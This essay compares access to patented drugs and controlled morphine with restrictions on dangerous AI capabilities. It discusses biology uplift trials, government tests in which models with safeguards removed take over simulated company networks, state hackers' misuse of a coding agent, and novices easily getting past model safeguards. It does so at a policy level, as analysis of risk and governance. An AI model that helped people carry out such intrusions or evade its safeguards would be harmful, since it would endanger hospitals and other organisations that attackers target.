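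Developing countries' demand for binding contracts with drug companies dominated the opening of the September round of talks on the Pandemic Agreement's pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Their insistence is easy to understand after Covid, when COVAX had orders with manufacturers but no power to make them deliver to it first. The round ended calmly but without consensus (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). After two more weeks of talks in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target.

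### Do cheap copies mean fewer new drugs?

Drug companies argue that copying existing medicines will lead to fewer new ones. A new drug can cost billions of dollars and take more than ten years to develop, and most candidates fail. Investors accept the risk because a patent protects a successful drug from competition for a time. If governments override patents whenever a drug becomes vital, the reward for developing drugs falls most for those that people need most. The HIV drugs that Indian companies copied existed partly because other companies had expected to profit from them.

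The US International Trade Commission's study concluded that patents generally help medical innovation more in developed countries than in developing ones. TRIPS extended strong patents to developing countries, where they do least for research, and raised prices there. Studies reviewed in *TRIPS to Where?* link stronger intellectual property rules to higher prices, lower use of treatment and changes in when new drugs reach the market. Correa points out that annual approvals of new medicines fell after TRIPS came into force, although its supporters had promised more innovation. This is weak evidence against that promise, because drugs take a long time to develop and approvals depend on many other things.

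*Profits First, Health Second* quotes two drug company chiefs who made the same case more bluntly. After India licensed a copy of Bayer's cancer drug Nexavar, Marijn Dekkers of Bayer said, "We did not develop this product for the Indian market". Daniel Vasella of Novartis said that nobody could expect a profit-making company to produce new drugs for developing countries, and that doing so systematically would need a different system. If companies never planned to profit from poor patients, selling those patients cheap copies does little to weaken the incentive to develop drugs. But for the same reason, cheap copies won't get anyone to study diseases that mainly affect the poor.

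The industry's argument is much stronger against compulsory licences in rich countries, where it earns most of its money and where such cases are now more common. Vertex's drugs for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs, have greatly improved patients' health and survival, but the company charges hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for them in many rich countries. Dunn and colleagues cite estimates that generic competition could cut the price by 90% and that as few as 12% of patients worldwide receive the best treatment. Vertex has refused to license the drugs for poorer countries. A licence limited to those countries would probably have cost Vertex little, while one in Britain or Germany might deter future investors.

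AI developers can also argue that they need revenue from current models to pay for the next ones. One possible compromise, as in the HIV settlement, is to charge high prices in rich countries and low ones elsewhere. A developer can do this for a model on its own servers by setting prices according to the customer's location, but not for downloadable weights, because people in California could download a copy released for Kenya the same day.

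### HIV drugs armed nobody

In all these disputes, both sides agreed that it would be good for more sick people to get the medicine, but they disagreed about who should pay for research and who should control production. Some early critics worried that patients who took HIV drugs irregularly would breed resistant strains, but criminals had no use for the pills. Wider treatment also protected people who weren't taking the drugs, because effective treatment stops patients from passing on the virus.

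A compulsory licence suits that kind of conflict because a government can estimate the patent holder's lost sales and the manufacturer can pay a royalty. If the price or the list of countries turns out to be wrong, the parties can change it the following year. When someone releases an AI model that can break into hospital computers, the people at risk are mostly people other than the developer, and paying the developer a royalty doesn't help them.

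The virus samples covered by the Pandemic Agreement's annex are more like dangerous AI than HIV pills are, because a careless or malicious laboratory could start an outbreak with them. Negotiators therefore don't propose to give them to everyone. Under both models, a laboratory would have to accept binding terms on safety, permitted uses and onward transfers before it received a sample, whereas patients didn't have to sign such an agreement to take HIV pills. Pharmacies face the same difficulty with medicines that people can abuse, such as morphine.

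## What happened when a needed medicine could also be abused?

Morphine relieves severe pain, and doctors also give it to dying patients who are struggling to breathe. WHO has listed it as an essential medicine since 1977. But it is addictive, and an overdose can kill. Morphine is an opioid, as are codeine, oxycodone, fentanyl and heroin. Governments have to get medical opioids to patients while keeping them from people who would misuse or sell them, and a 1961 treaty covers both tasks.

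### How the Single Convention works

The United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* obliges governments to limit the production, trade, use and possession of narcotic drugs to medical and scientific purposes. Its preamble calls their medical use "indispensable" and says countries must make adequate provision for it. By November 2024, 186 states had joined the amended version. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which has thirteen members elected by the UN's Economic and Social Council, oversees the system.

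A country that wants to import morphine for its hospitals goes through four steps:

1. The government estimates how much of the drug the country will need next year, and INCB confirms the figure. The estimate limits how much the country may make and import, though the government can ask for more during the year.
2. The government licenses the companies that make, trade or distribute the drug. Patients need a prescription.
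3. For each shipment, the importing country issues a permit. The exporting country checks that the permit is genuine and that the amount fits within the importer's estimate, and only then issues its own permit.
4. Both governments report their trade to INCB every quarter, and their consumption and stocks every year. INCB compares the two sets of records and asks about any mismatch.

If a government submits no estimate, INCB sets one for it, so the country doesn't lose its supply. INCB did this for 33 countries in 2024. It also questioned 32 countries about mismatches in their trade records for 2023. Most of the explanations it had received by November involved clerical errors.

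*International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (UN Information Service, 2026) reports that very little of the legally produced supply leaks into illegal markets. This is the International Narcotics Control Board's assessment of its own system, and it applies much better to international shipments than to pills that patients have already taken home.

### Who gets the morphine

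The system has done far less for patients. *Alleviating the access abyss in palliative care and pain relief* (Knaul, Farmer and colleagues, 2017), the report of a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet*, compared the supply of medical opioids with the number of seriously ill patients who needed palliative care to relieve their suffering. Low-income countries received 0.1 of the 298.5 tonnes of opioids, in morphine equivalent, distributed worldwide each year.

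| Country | Opioids per patient in need, per year (mg of morphine equivalent) | Share of need met |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 68,194 | 3,090% |
| United States | 55,704 | 3,150% |
| Mexico | 562 | 36% |
| China | 314 | 16% |
| Uganda | 53 | 11% |
| India | 43 | 4% |
| Haiti | 5.3 | 0.8% |
| Nigeria | 0.8 | 0.2% |

The figures are averages for 2010 to 2013. The North American figures include a lot of prescribing for other conditions, some of it harmful.

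WHO's *Left behind in pain* (2023) found that median morphine use per person was 63 times higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones. In its survey of people who work on the problem, half of the respondents in low-income countries said that at least eight in ten patients who needed a strong opioid didn't get one.

There has been almost no progress since. In 2018, 79% of the world's people, mostly in poorer countries, used 13% of the morphine that went to pain relief. In 2024, 82% used 14%, INCB president Sevil Atasoy told a United Nations meeting in June 2026.

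### Why cheap morphine doesn't reach patients

The world isn't short of morphine. Stocks of the poppy material it comes from rose in 2023, and manufacturers turn most of the morphine they make into other drugs. INCB (2026) suggests some governments ask for too little morphine.

*Calculating worldwide needs for morphine for pain in advanced cancer* (Clark, Crowther and colleagues, 2022) tested that explanation with INCB's own formula, which assumes that 80% of people who die of cancer need 67.5 mg of morphine a day for their last 90 days, or about 6 grams each. A country with 10,000 cancer deaths a year would therefore need about 49 kg for these patients. In 2017, 70% of countries, down from 84% in 1997, submitted estimates too low to cover their cancer patients even if nobody else received any morphine.

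One reason is that INCB lets governments base an estimate on past use plus a margin. If hospitals used hardly any morphine last year because they couldn't get it, the government will ask for hardly any next year. A higher estimate allows a country to buy more, but several other obstacles make it hard to get morphine to clinics.

Strict national rules are one barrier to access. The convention sets minimum controls but allows governments to add more, as many have. Respondents to WHO's survey complained that laws focused too much on illegal use and that prescribing and dispensing required too much paperwork. In India, under a 1985 law and the state rules that followed from it, a hospital could need several licences from different departments, and one might expire before the next arrived.

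The same law frightened people who had permission, because it set a minimum sentence of ten years for many offences, so pharmacists had good reason not to stock morphine. Medical use of morphine in India fell by about 97% in the twelve years after the law passed. No treaty required that result, but harsh laws are more likely when governments have agreed by treaty to punish drug offences.

Many doctors and nurses have never learned to use morphine, and some believe that any patient who takes it will become addicted. Changing the law does little for patients whose doctor won't prescribe the drug.

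Cost matters less than it did for HIV drugs, because no patent covers plain morphine. Knaul and colleagues estimate that closing the worldwide gap would cost $145 million a year if every country paid the lowest prices that some rich countries pay. Poorer countries often pay much more. Rwanda paid almost six times the lowest international price for injectable morphine. Rosa, Knaul and colleagues (2025) add in *Towards opioid access without excess* that companies have little incentive to make the drug because it earns them so little.

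Supply chains are also unreliable, and a single late permit can hold up a delivery. In WHO's survey, one in four respondents in low- and middle-income countries said ordinary fast-acting morphine was available less than half the time, compared with one in 25 in rich countries.

The causes reinforce each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. A pharmacist who fears the police keeps no morphine, so local doctors never learn to prescribe it. Consumption stays low, and the ministry submits another low estimate.

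### Too many pills in North America

The United States made the opposite mistake. In the 1990s American doctors, encouraged by drug companies, began to prescribe opioids widely for long-term pain not caused by cancer, such as back pain. Purdue Pharma launched its slow-release oxycodone pill, OxyContin, in 1996 and promoted it as less addictive than it was. An affiliated company pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading the public about it. Heroin and illegally made fentanyl later became the main causes of opioid deaths. More than 600,000 people in the United States and Canada have died of opioid overdoses since 1999.

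This is strong evidence that a licensed supply chain doesn't make a useful drug safe to distribute widely. The manufacturers and doctors had licences, and the patients had prescriptions. The convention couldn't have prevented it, because each government estimates its own country's needs and American officials accepted rising sales as evidence of rising need. They let the national production quota for oxycodone grow several-fold between 2002 and 2013. Because quotas followed past consumption, they kept supply too high in the United States and too low in poorer countries.

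Governments then tightened their rules. World production of oxycodone fell from 138 tonnes in 2013 to 70 in 2022, before rising to 85 in 2023. *Opioids for medical use*, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, shows that the worldwide supply of strong opioid painkillers fell by a third between 2012 and 2024. Little of the supply that rich countries gave up went to patients elsewhere. Rosa and colleagues say that strict prescribing limits have also left some patients in pain, including people at the end of life.

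Controls can even obstruct treatment for opioid addiction, because the standard medicines, methadone and buprenorphine, are themselves opioids. Atasoy (2025) said in a statement to the Economic and Social Council that only about 10% of people with an opioid use disorder receive such treatment.

### The guidance that WHO withdrew

The epidemic also damaged the case for supplying more opioids to poorer countries. In May 2019 two members of the US Congress, Katherine Clark and Hal Rogers, published a report accusing Purdue of using experts and organisations it funded to influence WHO. They objected to WHO's 2011 guide to national drug policy and its 2012 guideline on treating children's pain. The 2011 guide had assured governments that opioids were safe if doctors prescribed them properly, with no need to fear dependence or accidental death.

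WHO withdrew both documents that year, citing new evidence and concern about the experts' conflicts of interest. Palliative care organisations protested that the congressional report contained errors and that patients in poor countries would suffer because of an American scandal. Rosa and colleagues complain that the withdrawal left health workers without international guidance for most of the Covid pandemic.

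WHO was right to drop the assurance about dependence, which American experience had shown to be badly wrong. But the shortage in poor countries was real regardless of who had paid the experts, and WHO could have corrected the faulty passages in less time than it took to replace the guidance. People who argue for wider access to a dangerous technology should expect similar trouble if its sellers pay for their work.

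### Kerala and Uganda

A government can relax its rules on morphine without setting off an epidemic of abuse, as the Indian state of Kerala did. After the national government proposed simpler rules in 1998, Kerala let approved palliative care centres stock oral morphine without a separate set of licences, provided they had trained staff and kept records.

M. R. Rajagopal, a doctor who worked in the Keralan city of Calicut, recalls a man with lung cancer who threatened to hang himself outside the clinic if its morphine hadn't arrived by his next visit. Stock-outs are no longer a problem for palliative care in Kerala, according to Knaul and colleagues. In *The Lancet* in 2001, Rajagopal and two American colleagues reported finding no misuse or diversion among 1,723 patients who had taken morphine home over two years. A clinic may miss some abuse by its own patients, but a large illegal trade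 would have been hard to overlook. Plain oral morphine has very little street value, so the result might not hold for a drug that dealers want more.

Most of India didn't follow Kerala, so the country as a whole met only 4% of its need. Parliament simplified the national law in 2014, but hospitals still had to learn to use it.

Uganda has very few doctors, so since 2004 it has let specially trained nurses and clinical officers prescribe morphine. A hospice charity mixes morphine powder into a cheap liquid, and the government supplies it free. Uganda met 11% of its need, nearly three times India's share and more than fifty times Nigeria's, but most Ugandan patients still didn't get enough pain relief.

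### When drug control limits research

Drug laws restrict scientists as well as doctors. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights objects in General Comment 25 that governments have put some drugs under the strictest controls without good scientific grounds. It gives the example of cannabis, which helps people with certain kinds of epilepsy. A ban on research into a controlled drug limits the right to science, so it must pass the Article 4 test. The committee also wants states to review their drug policies regularly.

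A strict classification makes research difficult, and without research it is hard to show that the classification is wrong. In December 2020 the UN's drugs commission voted 27 to 25 to remove cannabis from the convention's strictest list, where it had been for nearly sixty years. A government that restricts an AI model as dangerous could avoid some of this difficulty by giving independent researchers access from the start and setting a date for review.

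### What carries over to AI

The practice of licensing institutions carries over fairly well to AI. A country licenses suppliers and hospitals, which then answer for what their staff do, rather than applying to INCB for each cancer patient. A developer could similarly let a hospital network or a national cybersecurity agency use a flaw-finding tool without approving every scan. Kerala's experience suggests that it is better to have one competent office do the vetting than four.

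Quotas carry over to AI only for things that somebody can count. If a thief takes a kilogram of morphine, the warehouse is a kilogram short, and the stolen drug runs out as people use it. Chips can be counted in the same way, and a developer can count the requests that users send to a model on its own servers. But a thief who copies a model's weights may leave nothing missing, and the copy never runs out, so a single leaked file can supply everyone who has the hardware to run it.

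The victims also differ. Misused opioids mostly harm users and their families, while a criminal with a stolen hacking tool harms strangers. For both reasons, a rate of leakage that is tolerable for morphine could be far too high for the weights of a dangerous model.

The most useful idea to borrow is a duty to supply, which the convention has only in a weak form. INCB can recommend that other countries stop trading drugs with a state that seriously endangers the treaty's aims, but an embargo would make no sense as a remedy for a morphine shortage. Nobody faces a comparable penalty for leaving patients in pain. Clark and colleagues propose that INCB publish each country's calculated need next to its estimate and its consumption, so that voters and doctors can see the gap.

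A regulator could require something similar of anyone who restricts an AI tool. It could count the hospitals, water companies and other essential services that run vulnerable software, and publish how many have received a scan or a repair. The calculation would be rougher than the one for cancer pain, because security testing has no standard dose. But it would still show if a scheme had admitted forty large companies and no hospital outside rich countries. INCB sets estimates for governments that submit none, and the regulator could similarly reserve some use of the tool for countries without the staff to apply.

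Any such scheme needs money to process applications. Atasoy warned the Economic and Social Council in both 2025 and 2026 that the UN's budget crisis could leave INCB unable to handle estimates for hundreds of tonnes of medicines. Patients could then lose their supply even though no official had decided to refuse it. A licensing office for AI should therefore have a rule that lets hospitals keep their existing access for a limited time if the office falls behind on renewals.

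## Do restrictions on dangerous AI capabilities prevent harm, and for how long?

Withholding a model prevents harm only if it would have helped attackers do something they couldn't already do, and only until they can get the same help elsewhere. A model that a developer restricts this year may have a downloadable equivalent by next year. Morphine hasn't changed since 1961, so governments can run one licensing system for it for decades, but AI changes much faster. Although nobody can count the attacks that a restriction has prevented, researchers can measure how much models help people with dangerous tasks and how quickly freely available models match restricted ones.

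### Beginners in a laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were scoring higher than specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Written tests don't measure whether a beginner could do the physical work, so the research group Active Site ran a randomised controlled trial (RCT) that summer.

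*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), with the developers' safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

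Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. AI made no visible difference, but the trial could easily have missed one. The researchers expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks and usually got further before failing, so AI may have helped. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, a mild hindrance, to 2.62, a large help. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Unlike a real attacker, the participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

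Many people took the result to mean that chatbots can't make up for a lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a different explanation, based on the participants' chats and notebooks. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 succeeded. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used a combination and a method that could work, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was up to 41%, not 21%. The models had often given bad advice, including several mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

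This makes the trial a poor guide to current models and means it probably understates what they can add, though only another trial could show by how much. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by the biosecurity researchers Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also warns against relying on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

AI helps beginners much more with work they can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper reports this as "4.16 times more accurate", and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats that figure, but 4.16 is a ratio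 of odds.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. About 90% of the people using AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers and only trains it to refuse dangerous requests may therefore prevent very little harm.

It isn't clear how much such help raises the risk of an actual attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. This estimate is informed guesswork. Mid-2025 models almost certainly fell short of a fivefold benefit. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025, but by the time it published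 in February 2026, developers had replaced most of the models it had used. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial every six months.

### Breaking into simulated networks

The evidence about hacking is stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on short hacking exercises and on simulated company networks. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the model, which Anthropic had just restricted, solved 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model had solved any of them a year earlier. In three of ten attempts, it also took over a whole simulated network, a 32-step attack that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model started with access to the network, which was small and weakly defended, and nobody was trying to stop it.

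Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that an OpenAI model became the second to complete one of the simulated attacks, soon after Anthropic's.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by how long an expert would need for the hardest exercises that a model solves 80% of the time. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the newest models then beat the trend. The estimate is rough because the institute had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the exercises, and just six of them would take an expert eight hours or more.

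By December the AI Security Institute needed a harder network, so it built Zero Energy, which had better security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models broke through in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

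The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary customer could break into a real company. It is a better guide to what criminals could do with the weights of such a model, because they would also remove the safeguards. They would still face human defenders, however.

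Attackers have already used weaker models. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* describes how Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations in 2025. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic detected the campaign even though the product was open to the public, but it could not have done so if the hackers had been running a downloaded model.

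### Can small models find the same flaws?

Some sceptics think restrictions are pointless because attackers already have tools that are nearly as good. The research group Epoch AI examines their case in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Among other points, the sceptics note that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that wants the market to decide who gets these models, relies on an experiment by Aisle, a security start-up. Mythos became famous partly for finding a serious flaw in FreeBSD, a widely used operating system. Aisle tested eight models on the relevant code, and all eight detected the flaw. One was a small open model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

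However, giving a model the relevant code removes much of the work, because an attacker has to find the few lines that matter among the millions in an operating system. A model that flagged every piece of code would also have passed, so a fairer test would include plenty of sound code and count the false alarms. After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to turn it into a working break-in. Just Security considers the ability to do this the main advance in Mythos, since attackers have historically exploited only 5–6% of discovered flaws. The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy also suggests that differences between models matter more in a long attack than in spotting a single flaw.

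Aisle's result still matters because a patient attacker could feed a whole program to a cheap model piece by piece, and so could a defender. The hospital network may benefit more from checking its record software now with a cheap open model than from waiting for permission to use a better one.

### How long is the adaptation buffer?

An adaptation buffer is the time defenders have to prepare between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Its length depends heavily on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) puts that gap at about eight months in June 2026.

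The AI Security Institute published its own measurements of models' hacking ability the following month. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. It performed like a closed model from February 2026 on short exercises and like one from November 2025 on simulated networks, a lag of four to seven months. For most of 2025, open models had been six to ten months behind. The Decoder notes that open models are much cheaper to run than the closed ones.

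Four to eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the buffer for hacking, and the buffer seems to be shrinking. It could be longer after a sudden advance. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps the institute has seen, and GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps.

The buffer could also end early. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, partly by distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

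The delay that restrictions provide is harder to estimate for biology. Some developers withhold specialised biological AI tools and publish only a partial description of them. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can re-create such tools from the published information. If they can, withholding a tool protects the public only until somebody uses a capable enough agent to rebuild it.

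### When the price collapses

A dangerous capability becomes more widely available as it gets cheaper, even if no one releases anything new. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $277 in six months, $77 in a year and $6 in two years.

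A price of $1,000 would deter hardly any governments or criminal gangs, so the fall in price matters mostly because it allows attacks on a larger scale. At $50 a run, an attacker with $50,000 could try a thousand networks. If prices kept falling at Epoch's rate, the same money would pay for 13,000 attempts a year later.

However, benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of dangerous abilities. Benchmarks mostly consist of well-defined problems with answers that a computer can check, and developers can train a small model to do well on such problems without giving it the broader skill of a large one. In the Active Site trial, models' high scores on biology questions were a poor predictor of what beginners could do in the lab. Epoch's figure also covers only computing. Someone making a biological weapon also needs equipment, materials and time, and these are not getting 13 times cheaper each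 year.

An attack that will cost $6 in two years won't work if the system's owner has repaired the flaw by then, and defenders' scans will have become cheaper at the same rate. The outcome for the hospital network depends on whether anyone scans and repairs its software before the attackers arrive.

### Should governments slow the spread or build defences?

People who want to slow the spread of dangerous models argue that what defenders need most is time. Organisations often take weeks or months to install a software fix after a supplier issues it, because a faulty one can cause damage. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. If AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, a public release gives attackers many flaws to exploit. Giving selected defenders early access, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, lets them start on the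 fixes before any public release.

Another reason to keep a model on its developer's servers is that the developer can monitor how people use it. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which it blocked scientists who were using Claude for worrying biological research.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put resilience first, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that nonproliferation is very hard to enforce, concentrates power in a few companies, and leaves everyone exposed if a single developer slips. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which they wrote with Rishi Bommasani, calls resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. The shrinking lag of open models behind closed ones supports their view, since a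 policy is fragile if it works only while every capable developer in every country cooperates.

The R Street Institute argues that wide access favours defenders. Attackers can use a flaw only while it exists, but defenders can remove it permanently. A bank can also scan its own source code, which outsiders usually can't see. This argument is persuasive for banks, but less so for a hospital that runs software it didn't write, can't inspect and has no staff to repair.

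The two camps are closer than they seem, because a delay helps only if people use it to build defences, and that takes time. Ee and Kraprayoon support restrictions but compare them to a pandemic lockdown. China kept Covid out for two years but had vaccinated too few of its elderly people, so a wave of deaths followed when it reopened. Ee and Kraprayoon think governments should identify the most exposed organisations, pay for tools they can use, and send engineers to install them.

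The remaining disagreement is mostly about where to put money and political effort. For hacking, the case for resilience is stronger, because a restriction protects for less than a year, while a software fix lasts and can be copied at almost no cost once someone has written it.

The case for restrictions is stronger in biology, because the human body cannot be patched like software and vaccine factories take years to build. But a delay of a few months is too short to build those factories, so restrictions would have to last much longer to help much. Governments would also need defences that work whichever AI model an attacker has, such as checks on who orders synthetic DNA.

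### What a delay is worth to a poorer country

Small organisations have relied on being too obscure to attack. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that this worked because skilled hackers were scarce and had better targets. If a break-in costs $50 and needs no expert, even a poor hospital that could pay only a small ransom becomes worth attacking. Many such hospitals are in countries with few security specialists to help them recover.

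Suppose attackers get a capable model six months after its first demonstration. A large bank that starts checking and repairing its systems at once, and needs four months, finishes in time. A hospital network that also starts at once needs eighteen months because it has to replace old software that the supplier no longer maintains, so it is exposed for twelve months. If attackers had got the model immediately, the bank would have been exposed for four months and the hospital network for eighteen, so the delay spares the bank four months of exposure and the hospital network six.

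Each extra month of delay would help the hospital but not the bank. Poorer countries may therefore gain more from restrictions than rich ones, which would count against the view that restrictions are purely a way for rich countries to protect their lead. A well-prepared country also can't assume that a release is safe just because its own banks and hospitals could cope with it.

But the calculation holds only if the hospital starts work on the first day. If it gets a warning, money or technicians only when the model becomes public, the restriction postpones its eighteen months of exposure without shortening them. This is a realistic worry because large American firms dominated the first group to receive Mythos, and Just Security notes that schools, hospitals and utilities in many countries can't afford modern defences or get repairs for their old systems.

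Restrictions also deprive poorer countries of the restricted model's benefits, in security and other areas, while they wait for access. For a hospital in one of these countries, the delay is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to protect it. The US government is already spending more than $40 million on tools that automatically find and repair flaws in hospital systems, and sharing the finished tools abroad would cost far less than developing them again.

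The outlook is worse for a biological attack. If poorer countries depend on factories elsewhere for their defence against an engineered virus, as they did with Covid, they will still have to wait behind richer countries for supplies, even with six months' delay.

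## Should the weights of capable models be published?

Publishing a model's weights gives the hospital network a copy that nobody can cut off, and gives criminals one too.

### What a copy gives that a service doesn't

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). They came back on 1 July. A hospital that had built its triage system on Fable 5 would have lost that system overnight, while a hospital with a downloaded model could have kept using it.

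A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can keep patients' records in the building. The copy also stays as it was when the staff tested it, whereas the developer of a hosted model can change how it answers or retire it.

Countries can adapt a published model to their own language by training it further on local text, which costs far less than training a new model from scratch. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects built wholly or partly on the open models of the French developer Mistral, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones. Some developers of closed models also let customers adjust them, but the developer decides how much customers can change and keeps the adjusted model on its own servers.

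Outside researchers gain the most from published weights, because they can study the model's internals and repeat an old experiment on the same version, even if the developer has gone out of business. But publishing the weights isn't enough to make the science open, because most developers keep their training data secret.

### Who uses open models

For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models. Software discarded false matches ("solar" usually refers to energy, not the SOLAR model), articles that only mentioned a model, and statements that the authors had used AI to help write the paper. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors had used a model as a research tool or studied one.

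Papers that used only one family of models are the most informative, because their authors had to choose one. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of these papers used an open-weight family. The share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026. The share using Alibaba's Qwen, which is mostly open, rose to 22.0%. Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%, and Mistral's models had 0.8%.

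Chinese models made up about 60% of the open-weight choices. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model in 2026, against 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Chinese institutions were slightly less likely than others to pick an open model from elsewhere, so openness itself probably didn't attract them. These geographical estimates are less certain than the totals, because Dunivin couldn't identify the authors' country for about 60% of the 2026 papers that relied on Qwen. The study also covers only published research, and a clinic or a small company may choose quite differently.

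The strongest open model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives it 337 points on an index that combines many tests and places it about three months behind the best closed models, which had reached 368. Amazon's Ergo led the American open models with 323. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, published GLM-5.3 in October.

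Moonshot has commercial reasons to publish its models' weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that three days after Moonshot unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July, the company ran out of computing capacity and had to stop taking new subscribers. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own chips. The licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, and the company's income from its own paid service has reportedly tripled since the release.

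Those details of the licence and the income come from Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). Sharma doubts that open weights make a country independent for long. A government that downloads Kimi can keep it for ever, but it will want the next version, which Moonshot may not publish. The chips, cloud services and trained engineers around the model may also come from China. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sharma accepts that the dependence is still shallow, since a ministry can switch models fairly cheaply. Several developers in South-east Asia already mix American and Chinese models so that they can switch.

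### What the developer can no longer do

A developer that hosts a model can watch for misuse, correct mistakes and withdraw the model. Suppose a triage assistant turns out to recommend the wrong dose of a children's medicine. A developer that hosts the assistant can correct the dose for every hospital the same evening. If hospitals have downloaded the model, the developer can only publish a corrected version and hope they all install it.

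More than 230 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting open models. The signatories include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but not Anthropic. The letter concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace. It argues that closed models also carry risks, because a few companies become single points of failure and outsiders can't see when something goes wrong. It also compares open models to open-source software, which has become more secure because so many people inspect it.

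The comparison with open-source software is only partly right. Volunteers who find a flaw in an open-source program can read the code, repair it and send everyone the repair, but nobody can read a file of weights in that way. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, adds that openness lets users remove a model's safety training, which has no real equivalent in ordinary software. Outsiders who study an open model may well help its developer make the next one safer, but this does not fix the copies already in circulation.

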